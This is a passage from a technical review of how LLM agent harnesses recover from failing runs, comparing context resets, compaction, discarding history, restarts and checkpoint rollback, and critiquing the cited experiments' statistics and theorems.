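Khanal and colleagues ran one related test in their second harness, which gave the agent a scratchpad for notes. On the two longer groups of tasks, the scratchpad didn't improve the average partial credit of any of the ten models. Kimi K2.5 fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral 24B fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The other eight fell by at most 0.08. Khanal and colleagues blame the overhead, since each note takes a step to write and then takes up room in every prompt.

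This matters for resets because a fresh agent knows only what is in the notes and what it can find in the environment. If agents write poor notes, or spend too many steps on them, resets will work less well too. But the test measures the harm from note-taking much better than the benefit. The agent still had its full history, so the notes mostly repeated what was already in the context, whereas after a reset they would replace it.

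A reset on a meltdown signal can also pass the agent's confusion to its successor if the confused agent writes the handover notes. For example, the vending agent that announced the closure of its business would presumably have written in its notes that the business had closed.

### What sets off a reset

A harness may clear the context because something signals that the run is failing, as Khanal and colleagues recommend. It may also do so on a schedule, like the daily resets in Bansal and colleagues' wholesale simulation, or because the context is full. Nearly all the published evidence concerns the last two kinds of reset, which affect healthy runs as well as failing ones.

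Resets could do harm on a schedule and still help when a failure signal triggers them. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs are failing, and that a reset raises the success rate of failing runs from 20% to 50% but lowers that of healthy runs from 90% to 85%. Resetting every run gains 30 successes and loses 45. If a detector catches 70% of the failing runs and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, resetting only the flagged runs gains 21 successes and loses about 2.

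The experiments closest to a failure-triggered reset had mixed results. Duan and colleagues paired an alarm with summarisation and modestly lowered loop rates, while Gumaan's small model repeated itself far more after the harness deleted its failed attempts. Neither experiment gave the agent a fresh context with a handover.

### A model of contaminated retries

The theoretical case for clearing the context comes from Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*. Yang treats an attempt as a chain of tool calls that succeeds only if every call does. After a failed attempt, the record of the failure stays in the context and raises the error rate of each later call. If p₀ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds and p₁ the lower chance for each attempt after a failure, the chance of success within K attempts is

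P = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

The first term is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The second is the chance that it fails and at least one of the remaining K − 1 attempts succeeds.

Yang applies this to Verdent, a coding agent that resolved 76.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 76.1% chance of success, Verdent would have resolved 98.6% within three. To match the observed 81.2%, the chance of success with a failed attempt in the context (p₁) has to fall to 11.3%. On this account, clearing the context before each retry would resolve 21% more issues within three attempts.

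Yang reports that the model fits with an error below 0.001, but Yang chose the free parameter p₁ to reproduce the only figure the model was fitted to. Any three-attempt result from 76.1% to 100% would have fitted equally well. It is also unclear whether the failed attempts were in the context. Yang quotes Verdent's description of "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", which would also describe three fresh starts.

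The paper's own data on fresh starts are the best test of the explanation. Two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands, made five attempts that each began with a clean context, so nothing could have contaminated them. The table's last column gives the p₁ that makes Yang's formula match the observed result. Yang calculated only the value for Verdent, and the other two come from the same formula.

| Agent | Attempts | Solved on first attempt (%) | Expected in all, if independent (%) | Observed in all (%) | Fitted p₁ (%) |
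|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 3 | 76.1 | 98.6 | 81.2 | 11.3 |
| USEagent | 5 | 33.2 | 86.7 | 49.5 | 6.8 |
| OpenHands | 5 | 26.8 | 79.0 | 44.1 | 6.5 |

The formula would indicate severe contamination even in agents that had none. Yang attributes the two gaps for fresh starts to differences in task difficulty and calls this a separate problem. The same differences could explain Verdent's result, because the issues that remain after a first attempt are harder than average. Suppose Verdent always solves 69.3% of the issues, never solves 17.1%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 13.6% on any attempt. It would then solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, which are the observed rates, whether or not anyone cleared its context.

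So these data can't show whether clearing the context helps. Yang's theorem that a clean restart is always better doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that a failed attempt makes the next one worse. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with planted errors is better evidence that past mistakes can do harm. To test Yang's claim properly, researchers would need to retry the same failed tasks with and without the record of the earlier attempt.

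### Does a shorter context slow the decline?

If a long record is what harms agents, keeping the context short throughout should help. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found the opposite. Three of its four sets of tasks gave the model a series of instructions. The model had to update account balances and report one of them, follow a variable through reassignments among distractors, or apply edits to a short string in order. The tasks had 2 to 32 dependent steps, and each came in three forms:

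- one instruction per turn, with the full history
- one instruction per turn, with a bounded context made up of a carried-over state and a window of recent history
- all the instructions in a single turn

Success fell as the number of steps grew in every form. Each doubling of the steps cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 36% with the full history and by 50% with the bounded context. After one doubling, a model that had succeeded 80% of the time would succeed 72% of the time with the full history and 67% with the bounded context. When all the instructions were given at once, success started lower but declined at about the same rate as with the full history. The paper concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

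The results suggest that agents can decline without a growing context. They are weaker evidence that a long context is harmless, since 32 short instructions are far too few to fill a modern model's context. The steeper decline may also come from lost information. To report a balance, a model needs the earlier transactions or a correct running total, and if the carried-over state contains an error, the model can't check it against the earlier transactions.

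This bounding differs from rescuing a failing run because it applied to every run from the first step, and no run got a fresh start after going wrong. It also covered only the three sets of tasks with instructions supplied in advance, not the fourth, in which the agent chose its own tool calls. The models included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old.

One of the paper's headline calculations is also wrong as stated. It assumes that the success rate over H steps is the per-step reliability to the power H, and projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%. This error doesn't affect the comparison between full and bounded contexts, which comes from measured success rates.

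### What compaction does to an agent

Most harnesses compact the context when it fills up, and researchers have studied compaction more carefully than resets. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks in AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps that agents operate through API calls. Whenever the history exceeded a set budget, the harness replaced it with a summary, and later summaries built on earlier ones.

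Agents completed fewer tasks as the budget shrank, and their results became less consistent. An agent sometimes solved a task in both of its two attempts with a larger budget but in only one with a smaller budget. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports the same pattern over three attempts and that agents with smaller windows also took more steps.

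Dropping the oldest steps without a summary did about as well as summarising at budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Summarising was much better only at the tightest budget, where agents completed 72.8% of tasks with it and 42.2% without it. AppWorld suits dropping steps because an agent can look up the apps' data again if it loses an earlier result.

Min and colleagues then isolated the effect of a single compaction. For each of 590 points where the harness had compacted the context, they restored the apps to their state at that moment and let the agent continue for up to five actions. They did this several times with the context from just before the compaction and several times with the context from just after. Everything else was the same, so any consistent difference came from the summary.

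With the summary, the apps rejected the agent's first action more often, with about one extra rejection for every nine continuations. Repeats of earlier calls rose only slightly at first, then more from the second action, as if the agent were going back to recover information it had lost. Chen and colleagues cite this finding when they say that repeated compaction increases repeated exploration.

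Min and colleagues think a summary can keep the facts but lose the agent's place in the task. A raw record shows the agent's last action and its result, while a summary replaces these with a general account of progress and plans. In one test, they sampled the agent's next action under different contexts at the point where it was about to end its run. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the run in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when it had only the most recent steps. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of missing information from the effect of the agent using the remaining information poorly.

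They also measured how much the agent's choice of next action under different contexts differed from its choice with the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical choices) to 1 (no overlap). Keeping an old summary and adding the recent steps word for word gave 0.149. Merging the recent steps into a new summary gave 0.233, and leaving them out gave 0.289. Leaving them out is much like having the agent resume from old notes with no record of its latest work.

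Whether such a shift helps or harms depends on the run. A healthy agent should mostly act as it would have with its full history, so changing its behavior is likely to do damage. An agent that is about to run the same failed command for the tenth time needs to do something else. Because the experiment treats behavior with the full history as the standard, it is good evidence about routine compaction but weak evidence about whether clearing the context rescues a failing run.

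Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on agents prone to loops. They ran Qwen3-8B on CodeGym with several ways of shortening the history, in most cases once it exceeded 4,096 tokens.

| What the agent keeps | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Stored history, retrieved when relevant | 42.7 | 27.7 |
| Summary by ACON, a method with improved instructions for summarising | 46.3 | 29.3 |
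| Standard summary | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| Recent steps only | 65.3 | 18.0 |

All the shortened versions led to more loops and fewer solved tasks than the full history. Keeping only the recent steps did worst here, although it had held up well in AppWorld. MiniMax-M3 is a far more capable model than Qwen3-8B, which may be part of the reason.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of listing the agent's earlier actions in the summary, including a trace of every call and a ledger of actions already tried, and the agent still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. In a quarter of the runs with standard summaries, it repeated a call even though the exact text of that call was still in its context. So a handover note that lists failed actions may not stop a small model from repeating them.

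The budgets in both studies are far smaller than the context windows of current models. A harness with room for hundreds of thousands of tokens compacts much less often, so the harm per run is probably smaller in practice.

### Discarding the history in search tasks

The strongest evidence for resets comes from agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. When the context gets too long, some harnesses reset it by deleting every earlier tool call and result. The agent then starts again from the original question, without notes. Developers call this Discard-all and credit it to DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model.

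*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that Discard-all improved accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Accuracy rose by 10.58 points to 57.61% on the English version and by 9.58 points to 67.13% on the Chinese version. According to the paper, a context often fills up because the agent chose a poor search plan early on and kept adding to it. A full context is therefore a rough sign of failure in search tasks, which makes this result the closest evidence for what Khanal and colleagues recommend.

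The comparison probably overstates the benefit of resets, though. Without Discard-all, an agent that has filled its context has little or no room to continue, so part of the gain comes from having more room to search. A stuck agent with plenty of room left might gain less from a reset.

Search also suits resets better than most agent work, because reading web pages changes nothing. After the harness clears the context, the agent can read the same pages again, and it won't run into a half-finished edit it doesn't remember making. It loses only the time it spent and any clues it had found.

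Those clues can matter a lot. *AgentSwing* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a rapper. By turn 23, its context contained several wrong guesses and one new clue that pointed to the right person. The harness tried three ways of continuing from there:

- After clearing everything, the agent went back to a broad search.
- With a summary, it kept its leading guess, which was wrong.
- With only the most recent turns, it followed the new clue and soon reached the answer.

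In another case in the same paper, clearing everything was the best choice. AgentSwing tries the alternatives for a few turns and then picks the most promising. This takes more computing, but nobody has to know in advance which one will work.

A harness can also combine the methods. *GLM-5* (2026) describes one that replaces the results of older tool calls with a short placeholder, and clears the whole history only if the context still grows past 32,000 tokens. The combination did better than Discard-all alone at every budget tested and reached a final score of 75.9.

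Resets help less when the search is harder. *LoHoSearch* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with resets once the context window was 80% full. The best set-up cleared the history and had a separate check confirm that an answer met every condition in the question. This raised the score by 14.03 points on BrowseComp but by only 6.8 on LoHoSearch's own, harder questions, where it reached 16.82%. Because the set-up included the check, neither gain can be attributed to the reset alone.

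Resetting earlier is not always better. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) varied how long the history could grow before the harness discarded it. With lower limits, fewer searches ended inconclusively, but the agents made more tool calls and left more runs unfinished, possibly because an agent that restarts too often doesn't get far enough to answer.

Even DeepSeek keeps some context by default. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that when a harness removed the model's earlier reasoning between tool calls, the model had to work through the whole problem again for each call. The developers therefore kept the reasoning until the user sent a new message. The newer V4 models, which have a million-token context, keep it even after a new message when they are using tools, according to a passage from DeepSeek's report quoted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM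 Contexts* (2026).

### Scheduled resets in long coding runs

Coding agents leave files behind, so an agent given a fresh context has to continue work already under way. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of that work, agents in new sessions left features incomplete, duplicated earlier work, or declared the project finished too soon.

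Anthropic's solution was to prepare the handover before the work began. In the first session, an agent set up a feature list, a version-control repository and a progress file. In each later session, a coding agent did a limited amount of work and left the code clean for the next agent. Much of the handover was then in the files, where the next agent could check it, so less depended on what the last agent happened to write down.

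In a later engineering post, written after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains why compaction had not been enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its perceived context limit, a behaviour Anthropic calls context anxiety. Compaction shortened the history but didn't give the model a fresh context, so the behaviour could persist. Starting a new agent with a structured handover solved the problem, but it made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and took longer.

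The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" on that model. A single model release can make a reset policy out of date, so operators who adopt one should retest it on each new model.

The posts report engineering observations, not a controlled comparison. The agent with context anxiety stopped too soon but was still coherent, so it was not in a meltdown. The posts show that a reset can fix a problem that compaction leaves in place, but not that a reset can rescue an agent stuck in a loop.

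Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, describe something closer to a meltdown in a newer model. They put coding agents, most of them based on Claude Opus 4.7, in control of a body on a simulated island for 30 hours, with no assigned task. The agents could move around and pick up, stack and throw objects. The coding assistant compacted its context automatically, but after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idling loops.

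Cloos and colleagues responded by resetting the session every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files, which included a log of events and a file of general knowledge and techniques. The new session began with the full text of the knowledge file and a one-line summary of each event. They say this helped, but they don't report a comparison with runs that had no resets.

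The improvement may not have come from clearing the context alone, because the harness also put the island's objects back in their original places every hour. Each reset was therefore closer to a full restart with notes than to a context reset. An agent that had lost an object in the sea got it back, along with a tidy island to build on. The agents also had no task to fail at, so idling may have been a reasonable response to running out of ideas. The resets didn't eliminate idling completely, either. In hour 17, one agent finished a spiral of blocks, announced that it was resting, and answered several prompts to continue with a single full stop.

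This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's experience, since Opus 4.7 is newer than the model that no longer needed resets, but the working conditions were very different. Anthropic's coding agents had a detailed specification to work through and another agent testing the result, so they always had something to do next. The island agents had to invent their own activities for 30 hours. External direction may reduce the need for resets.

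### Errors that survive a reset

A mistake that the agent has written in its notes remains after the context is cleared. One island agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed on anything. It could have accepted this without question for several sessions, but it eventually tried again from a different height and succeeded.

Cloos and colleagues also directly tested how much the notes mattered by giving the agents measurable goals after the 30 hours, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. Agents with notes from the island generally did better than new agents. Deleting the entry on a useful technique made an agent worse at the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief made an agent better. Notes can therefore carry both useful skills and harmful false beliefs into a fresh context.

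To limit the damage, the instructions for the knowledge file required the agent to mark what it had tested and what it only suspected, and to correct a belief as soon as it proved false. A harness could require the same in a handover after a meltdown. In the billing agent's notes, "the test fails because a configuration file is missing" would count as tested if the notes included the error message, and "the date function is now correct" would count as suspected until the test passed.

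Another safeguard is to keep the old record outside the context, as Anthropic's managed service does. Anthropic warns that irreversibly discarding text can cause failures, because it is hard to know what later steps will need. Its service stores every event of a session in a permanent log, and a harness can retrieve any part of it, including the steps just before a particular action. After a reset, the new agent could start without the loop in its context and still look up why an earlier agent changed a file. A bad handover would then do less harm, though the agent would first have to notice that something was missing.

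## Does going back to a checkpoint work better than restarting or carrying on?

Rollback is meant to undo the damage that a context reset would leave, while keeping the good work that a full restart would throw away. In the two main studies that compare these responses, rollback did better on average than carrying on or restarting. Most of the benefit depended on restoring the context and the environment together and giving the agent a note about what had failed.

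### What a rollback involves

A checkpoint has to save the context and the environment from the same step. If the harness restores the files from step 40 but keeps the context from step 60, the context will include edits that are no longer in the files. If it restores only the context, the agent will run into file changes that it has no record of.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a recovery layer that saves both at every call to the model. The context is the exact list of messages the model received. The environment is the agent's working folder, whose changes the layer records in a version-control repository outside that folder. A rollback then has four steps:

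1. The agent judges that its current path isn't worth continuing and asks for a list of earlier points. Each entry summarises what the agent did there and which files changed.
2. It picks a point and writes a note to carry back, covering ideas that proved false and alternatives to try.
3. The harness restores the folder and the context to that point. It takes the earlier replies and tool results from its log instead of running anything again.
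4. The harness adds the notes from all rollbacks so far to the context, and the agent continues.

One of their cases shows how this differs from the other responses. An agent based on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair faults in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged, because they test whether the library rejects bad files. The cataloguing program had a mode setting, and in the wrong mode it overwrote any unreadable file with a valid image.

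The agent that carried on repaired the library, but then chose the wrong mode and destroyed the six files. It later made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but they weren't the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements.

Each full restart restored the original files but undid the library repair. The agent restarted 26 times and failed in different ways, such as leaving out a changelog entry. Its last attempt met eight requirements.

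The agent with rollback also chose the wrong mode. It then went back to the point just before it ran the generator, which restored the six files and kept the repair. Its note described what the wrong mode does. The agent ran the generator again in the right mode and met all ten requirements.

This is close to an ideal case for rollback, because a single command did irreversible damage and most of the work before it was good. If an agent goes wrong at its first step, rolling back saves no more work than restarting.

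### How the three responses compare

Most of the evidence from Zhuang and colleagues comes from MettleBench, a benchmark they built from existing engineering tasks. Each of its 82 tasks has between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order whenever the agent submits its work. The agent never sees the list, but after each rejected submission it gets a plain description of the first requirement it has not met. The run ends when the agent completes the task or fails at the same requirement five submissions in a row, with no limit on steps or tokens.

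They also ran the comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks by other researchers. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Response | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 62.2 | 33.7 | 78.7 |
| Full restart with lessons | 78.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| Rollback | 87.8 | 51.2 | 83.1 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, these rates correspond to about 70 tasks for carrying on, 63 for restarting and 74 for rollback, so rollback beat carrying on by only four. Even if rollback solved every task that carrying on did plus four more, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The MettleBench results are more reliable. They average three runs, and rollback's lead over carrying on is statistically significant for both models. Its lead over restarting is also significant with GPT-5.4, but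 with GPT-5.4 mini the difference in completed tasks could be chance.

Restarting worked much better than carrying on in MettleBench, but worse in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The most likely reason is how Zhuang and colleagues chose MettleBench's tasks. They included a task only if doing its steps in the wrong order made a later requirement fail. In one task, the agent must remove leaked passwords from a project's history and also recover colleagues' lost work from the same history. Removing the passwords first permanently destroys the lost work. An agent that makes this mistake can't fix it by carrying on and needs a fresh copy of the environment. Where fewer mistakes are permanent, restarting mostly just discards the agent's progress.

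The same design favours rollback, so GPT-5.4's 25.6-point gain probably overstates what an operator would see on ordinary work. Still, each task has a known solution that doesn't require going back, and some model solved at least 70 of the 82 by carrying on.

Some of rollback's lead over restarting may also come from better notes rather than from where the run resumes. In the rollback condition, the agent wrote its own notes and could record anything it had learned. In the restart condition, a program assembled the notes from the checker's output, so they listed which requirements had failed but not what the agent had worked out about the files or tools.

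Rollback improved results by 16 to 26 points in all three harnesses that Zhuang and colleagues tried. It beat the best alternative by a small margin on tasks where carrying on produced short runs, and by a much larger margin on the rest. Trying to prevent errors worked less well than rolling back. GPT-5.4 completed only 34.1% of the tasks when a small model reviewed every action and blocked those it classified as unsafe.

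The recovery layer logs the token usage of every call, but the paper doesn't give totals in the main text or the appendix. Rolling back may well use fewer tokens than restarting, because a restart repeats the whole task, while a rollback adds the call that chooses the checkpoint and all the work after that checkpoint. Without the totals, readers can't tell how large that saving is, or how many extra tokens rollback uses to improve on carrying on.

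### Rescuing runs that have already failed

To test which response works once a run is failing, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 had carried on until the five-failure rule ended them. They made two copies of each run's final context and folder, gave the agent rollback tools in only one, and continued both. In both copies, they used the harness to tell the agent that its submissions had failed repeatedly and to ask it to work out what had gone wrong.

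Carrying on completed 4 of the 50 tasks (8%), and rollback completed 15 (30%). The difference is unlikely to be luck, because even if no run was rescued by both methods, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

The result also suggests that late rollbacks work less well than early ones. In the main comparison, agents had the rollback tools from the start. With GPT-5.4, agents that carried on failed in about 93 of 246 runs, and the matching rollback runs succeeded in 69 of those cases, or 74%. When agents got the tools only after five straight failures, the success rate was 30%. The 50 failed runs behind the 30% figure may have come from harder tasks than average, which would explain part of the gap. But an agent that has spent a long time on a wrong diagnosis may also be worse at choosing where to go back to.

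These agents were stuck, though not necessarily in a meltdown. The experiment also didn't test a restart or a fresh context from the same 50 endpoints, so it compares only two of the available responses.

### Half a rollback can be worse than none

Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the rollback at a time. All the results below are for GPT-5.4 on MettleBench.

| What the harness does | Tasks completed (%) |
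|---|---|
| Restores context and environment, adds a note | 87.8 |
| Restores the environment, adds a note, leaves the context | 65.9 |
| Carries on with no rollback | 62.2 |
| Restores context and environment, adds no note | 51.2 |
| Restores the context, adds a note, leaves the environment | 43.9 |

Rewinding only the context did much worse than carrying on. The restored context describes the files as they were at the checkpoint, but the files still contain the agent's later changes. An agent that carries on has a record of those changes.

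This matters for Khanal and colleagues' advice, which leaves open whether to undo later file changes. If the harness gives the agent an old context with newer files, following the advice could do more harm than leaving the agent alone. The result is less informative about a true context reset, because an agent with no record of the files has an obvious reason to inspect them, while one with an outdated record may see no need.

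Leaving out the note also made rollback worse than carrying on. The experiment used greedy decoding, so without a note the agent is likely to repeat its earlier decision, as Gumaan's small model did when the harness deleted its failed calls.

Leaving the context in place did less harm than the other omissions. The agent still had the record of its failed attempt, which could mislead it but also helped it avoid repeating its mistakes. But this version scored 65.9%, barely better than carrying on.

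*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way of separating the two, by clearing the environment and keeping the context. In each task, agents answered about 33 questions in a row about a dataset by running code in a notebook that kept its variables between questions. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. The most common failure was a correct analysis built on a wrong result from an earlier question.

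At one point in each task, the researchers wiped the notebook's variables, so the agent had to rebuild them from the conversation. They then compared its later answers with those from a run without the wipe. The wipe helped slightly when the run without it had answered at most 70% of these later questions correctly, but did substantial harm when that run had answered more than 70% correctly.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the wipe did nothing, because the groups depend on how well the uninterrupted run happened to do. After an unusually good or bad run, a second attempt will tend to be closer to average, with or without a wipe. It still makes sense that clearing corrupted variables helps and clearing good ones hurts, but a second uninterrupted run is needed to show how much of the difference is due to the wipe.

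The same benchmark gives a reason to have the harness restore old states rather than relying on the model to do so. Some questions required a result under an earlier version of the analysis, such as a score before a later correction. Across five models, accuracy was 22% on these questions and 44% on questions that set up something new. The questions about earlier versions may also come later in a task, when accuracy is lower anyway.

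### Choosing the checkpoint

The simplest policy is to restore the newest checkpoint, but that checkpoint may already contain the error. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. Checkpoint A holds an approved version. The agent then tries an edit, saves checkpoint B, and the edit fails a required check. When a later tool call fails, restoring the newest checkpoint brings back the failed edit.

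They therefore distinguish the newest saved state from the newest state that current evidence supports. That evidence can expire, so A may stop being a valid starting point if its approval lapses or the requirements change. A good final result doesn't prove that the agent chose the right state, because it could resume from B and happen to repair it. Their tests on file-editing tasks show that this can happen under rules they supplied, but don't measure how often it happens in practice.

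AgentRewind lets the agent that made the mistake choose the checkpoint. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, instead used separate calls to the same model to choose it. Their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, has rules for when to review a run, which checkpoint to restore, and what to remember.

A review takes place when the agent asks for a rollback or when a set number of steps has passed. The agent's request does nothing by itself, because the reviewer can refuse it. If the reviewer lets the run continue, it also gives an urgency score ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next review:

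L = 4 + (1 − ρ) × 4

The agent gets eight more steps if the run looks healthy (ρ = 0) and four if it looks worrying (ρ = 1). Under its instructions, the reviewer should not treat a single failed action as a reason to go back, since the agent may only have missed a preparatory step. It should approve a rollback when the agent is stuck in a loop or has stopped learning anything new.

If the reviewer approves, the model picks out a short stretch of the run that probably contains the mistake, then looks there for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent. Returning to that checkpoint removes the cause while keeping as much good work as possible.

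The notes have four parts: the goal, general facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. They deliberately leave out the agent's current situation. If an agent picks up a key and then returns to a point before it did so, "The key is in the kitchen drawer" is still useful, but "I have the key" is now false. The notes can still record that an earlier attempt obtained the key.

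### Results without an external checker

The Rollback-Induced Reflection paper tests its method on household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and research questions (GAIA). Unlike the agents on MettleBench, these agents got no description of the first unmet requirement, so the reviewer had to infer from the run that something was wrong. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed across the three benchmarks. The restart method, Reflexion, allows one new attempt with lessons from the first. GA-Rollback is an earlier rollback method.

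| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 39.2 | 62.9 | 71.9 |
| Restart with lessons (Reflexion) | 43.9 | 58.1 | 73.5 |
| GA-Rollback | 41.0 | 47.7 | 70.0 |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | 47.0 | 69.4 | 76.5 |

The gains over carrying on are 5 to 8 points, far below the 26 that AgentRewind achieved with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench. The tasks and models differ too, so the missing checker may explain only part of the difference.

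GA-Rollback did worse than carrying on with two of the three models, so being able to go back doesn't guarantee better results. On ScienceWorld it rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the new method. Frequent rollbacks can interrupt exploration that would have worked. Adding lessons between attempts raised GA-Rollback's average with DeepSeek-V3 from 47.7% to 61.2%, still slightly below carrying on.

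Restarting beat rolling back in one case, GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, by 52.6% to 50.7%. Yu, Yao and colleagues partly attribute this to the 24-step limit, which left few steps to continue after a rollback. Restarting had an advantage because each of its two attempts had its own 24-step limit.

On ScienceWorld, they also tested the parts of the method separately. Here is the percentage of tasks completed.

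| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 31.4 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Reviews and notes, no rollback | 34.0 | 70.5 | 75.6 |
| Reviews and rollback, agent sees no notes | 35.4 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Reviews, rollback and notes | 36.7 | 76.8 | 79.7 |

Removing the note from AgentRewind made it worse than carrying on, but here either half alone did a little better than carrying on. One difference is that a separate reviewer here still tracked earlier failures and could use them when choosing the next checkpoint, even though the acting agent couldn't see them.

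With Qwen3.8-27B, the agent completed 71.6% of the tasks when it always went back to the start but kept its notes, which is fewer than when it kept its notes and never went back. With the weakest model, how far back the run went made almost no difference. The agent completed 35.8% of the tasks by restarting and 36.7% with the full method.

The evidence for the variable review interval is weak. Replacing it with a fixed interval lowered DeepSeek-V3's result from 76.8% to 69.0%. But when the agent couldn't request reviews, the fixed interval did better than the variable one for both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.8-27B. An operator who wants a simple setup could probably start with a review about every six steps. With DeepSeek-V3, the full method added about ten model calls per ScienceWorld task, and tasks averaged 42 steps.

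### What the optimality theorem proves

The paper also contains a theorem that seems to guarantee the method is at least as good as simpler ones. Let V\* be the success rate of the best possible policy of a given kind. Then

V\*(any checkpoint allowed) ≥ V\*(only some checkpoints allowed)

A controller that can return to any checkpoint can also return to the start every time, so its best policy is at least as good as the best restart policy. This assumes that a restart uses the same resources and the same notes whether or not the controller can also return to later checkpoints.

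The theorem doesn't show that the reviewer will find the best policy, or even a good one. Yu, Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the theorem "a capacity statement rather than a performance guarantee". In their own tests, Qwen3.8-27B completed 75.6% of the ScienceWorld tasks when it had notes and no option to go back, but 72.0% when it chose a checkpoint in a single pass, without first narrowing the range. It did worse with the wider choice because it chose badly.

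### A bad note can defeat a good rollback

One failed run from the same paper shows how this can happen. The agent, based on DeepSeek-V3, had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It began by picking up a hand towel, and it could hold only one object at a time. Every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens", which the environment also returns for many other impossible actions.

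The agent failed because its hand was full, but the reviewer attributed the failure to the sink and the objects. The early rollbacks returned to the newest checkpoint that looked sound, where the agent was already holding the towel, because the model that chose the checkpoint counted holding the towel as progress.

The fourth rollback returned the agent to the start, where its hand was empty and the task was solvable, but it immediately picked up the towel again. By the end, it had written in its notes several times that nobody could pick up the cloth, the one object it needed. The run reached its limit of 100 steps after nine rollbacks, six of them to the same checkpoint.

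The instructions for writing up a failure require each note to state the conditions under which an action failed, because a note saying only that the action doesn't work would rule it out everywhere. False claims still got into the notes. A harness could reduce this risk by also storing the raw evidence. For example, "Picking up the cloth while holding a towel returned 'Nothing happens'" would not have ruled out the correct explanation.

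### Can agents repair errors without going back?

Rollback would matter less if agents could reliably repair the damage from their mistakes without going back. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this with 129 errors that agents had made in their own attempts at customer-service, tool-use and app-based tasks. For each error, the researchers restored the context and environment from just after the mistake and let other models continue. Because the mistake stayed in the environment, the experiment measures how well models repair errors and doesn't test rollback.

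The researchers tested twelve models on the errors with four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or instructions for repairing the error. A recovery counted as complete if the agent fixed the error, left protected data alone, finished the original task and, where there was a user, mentioned the error. The best model completed 16% of its recoveries with no help and 27% with the repair instructions. The researchers had demonstrated a fix for 57 of the errors and proved that 15 could not be fixed, so a perfect score was impossible.

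Stronger models did much better in some settings. With repair instructions, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 13 of the 18 customer-service errors that had a demonstrated fix. Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the same errors but did not recover completely from any of them.

In the tool-use tasks, knowing that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference to how often the models corrected it. For errors with a demonstrated fix, repair instructions raised the number of corrected runs from 10 to 70 out of 228. The models mostly lacked a way to reverse the action. A rollback provides one by returning the agent to the point before the mistake, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to undo it.

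An open model corrected the error with the help of instructions in 57 tool-use runs, but later undid the correction in 10 of them. Of 84 app-based runs that passed the task's own test, 40 still contained the original error, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. Task success rates can therefore make carrying on look safer than it is.

Dokme and colleagues also looked for the point at which an error became impossible to repair. In every case where they could identify that point exactly, it was the mistaken action itself. A harness that saves only after a successful check may therefore have to go back many steps. Saving before every action, as both rollback systems do, means that little work is lost.

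### What a rollback can't undo

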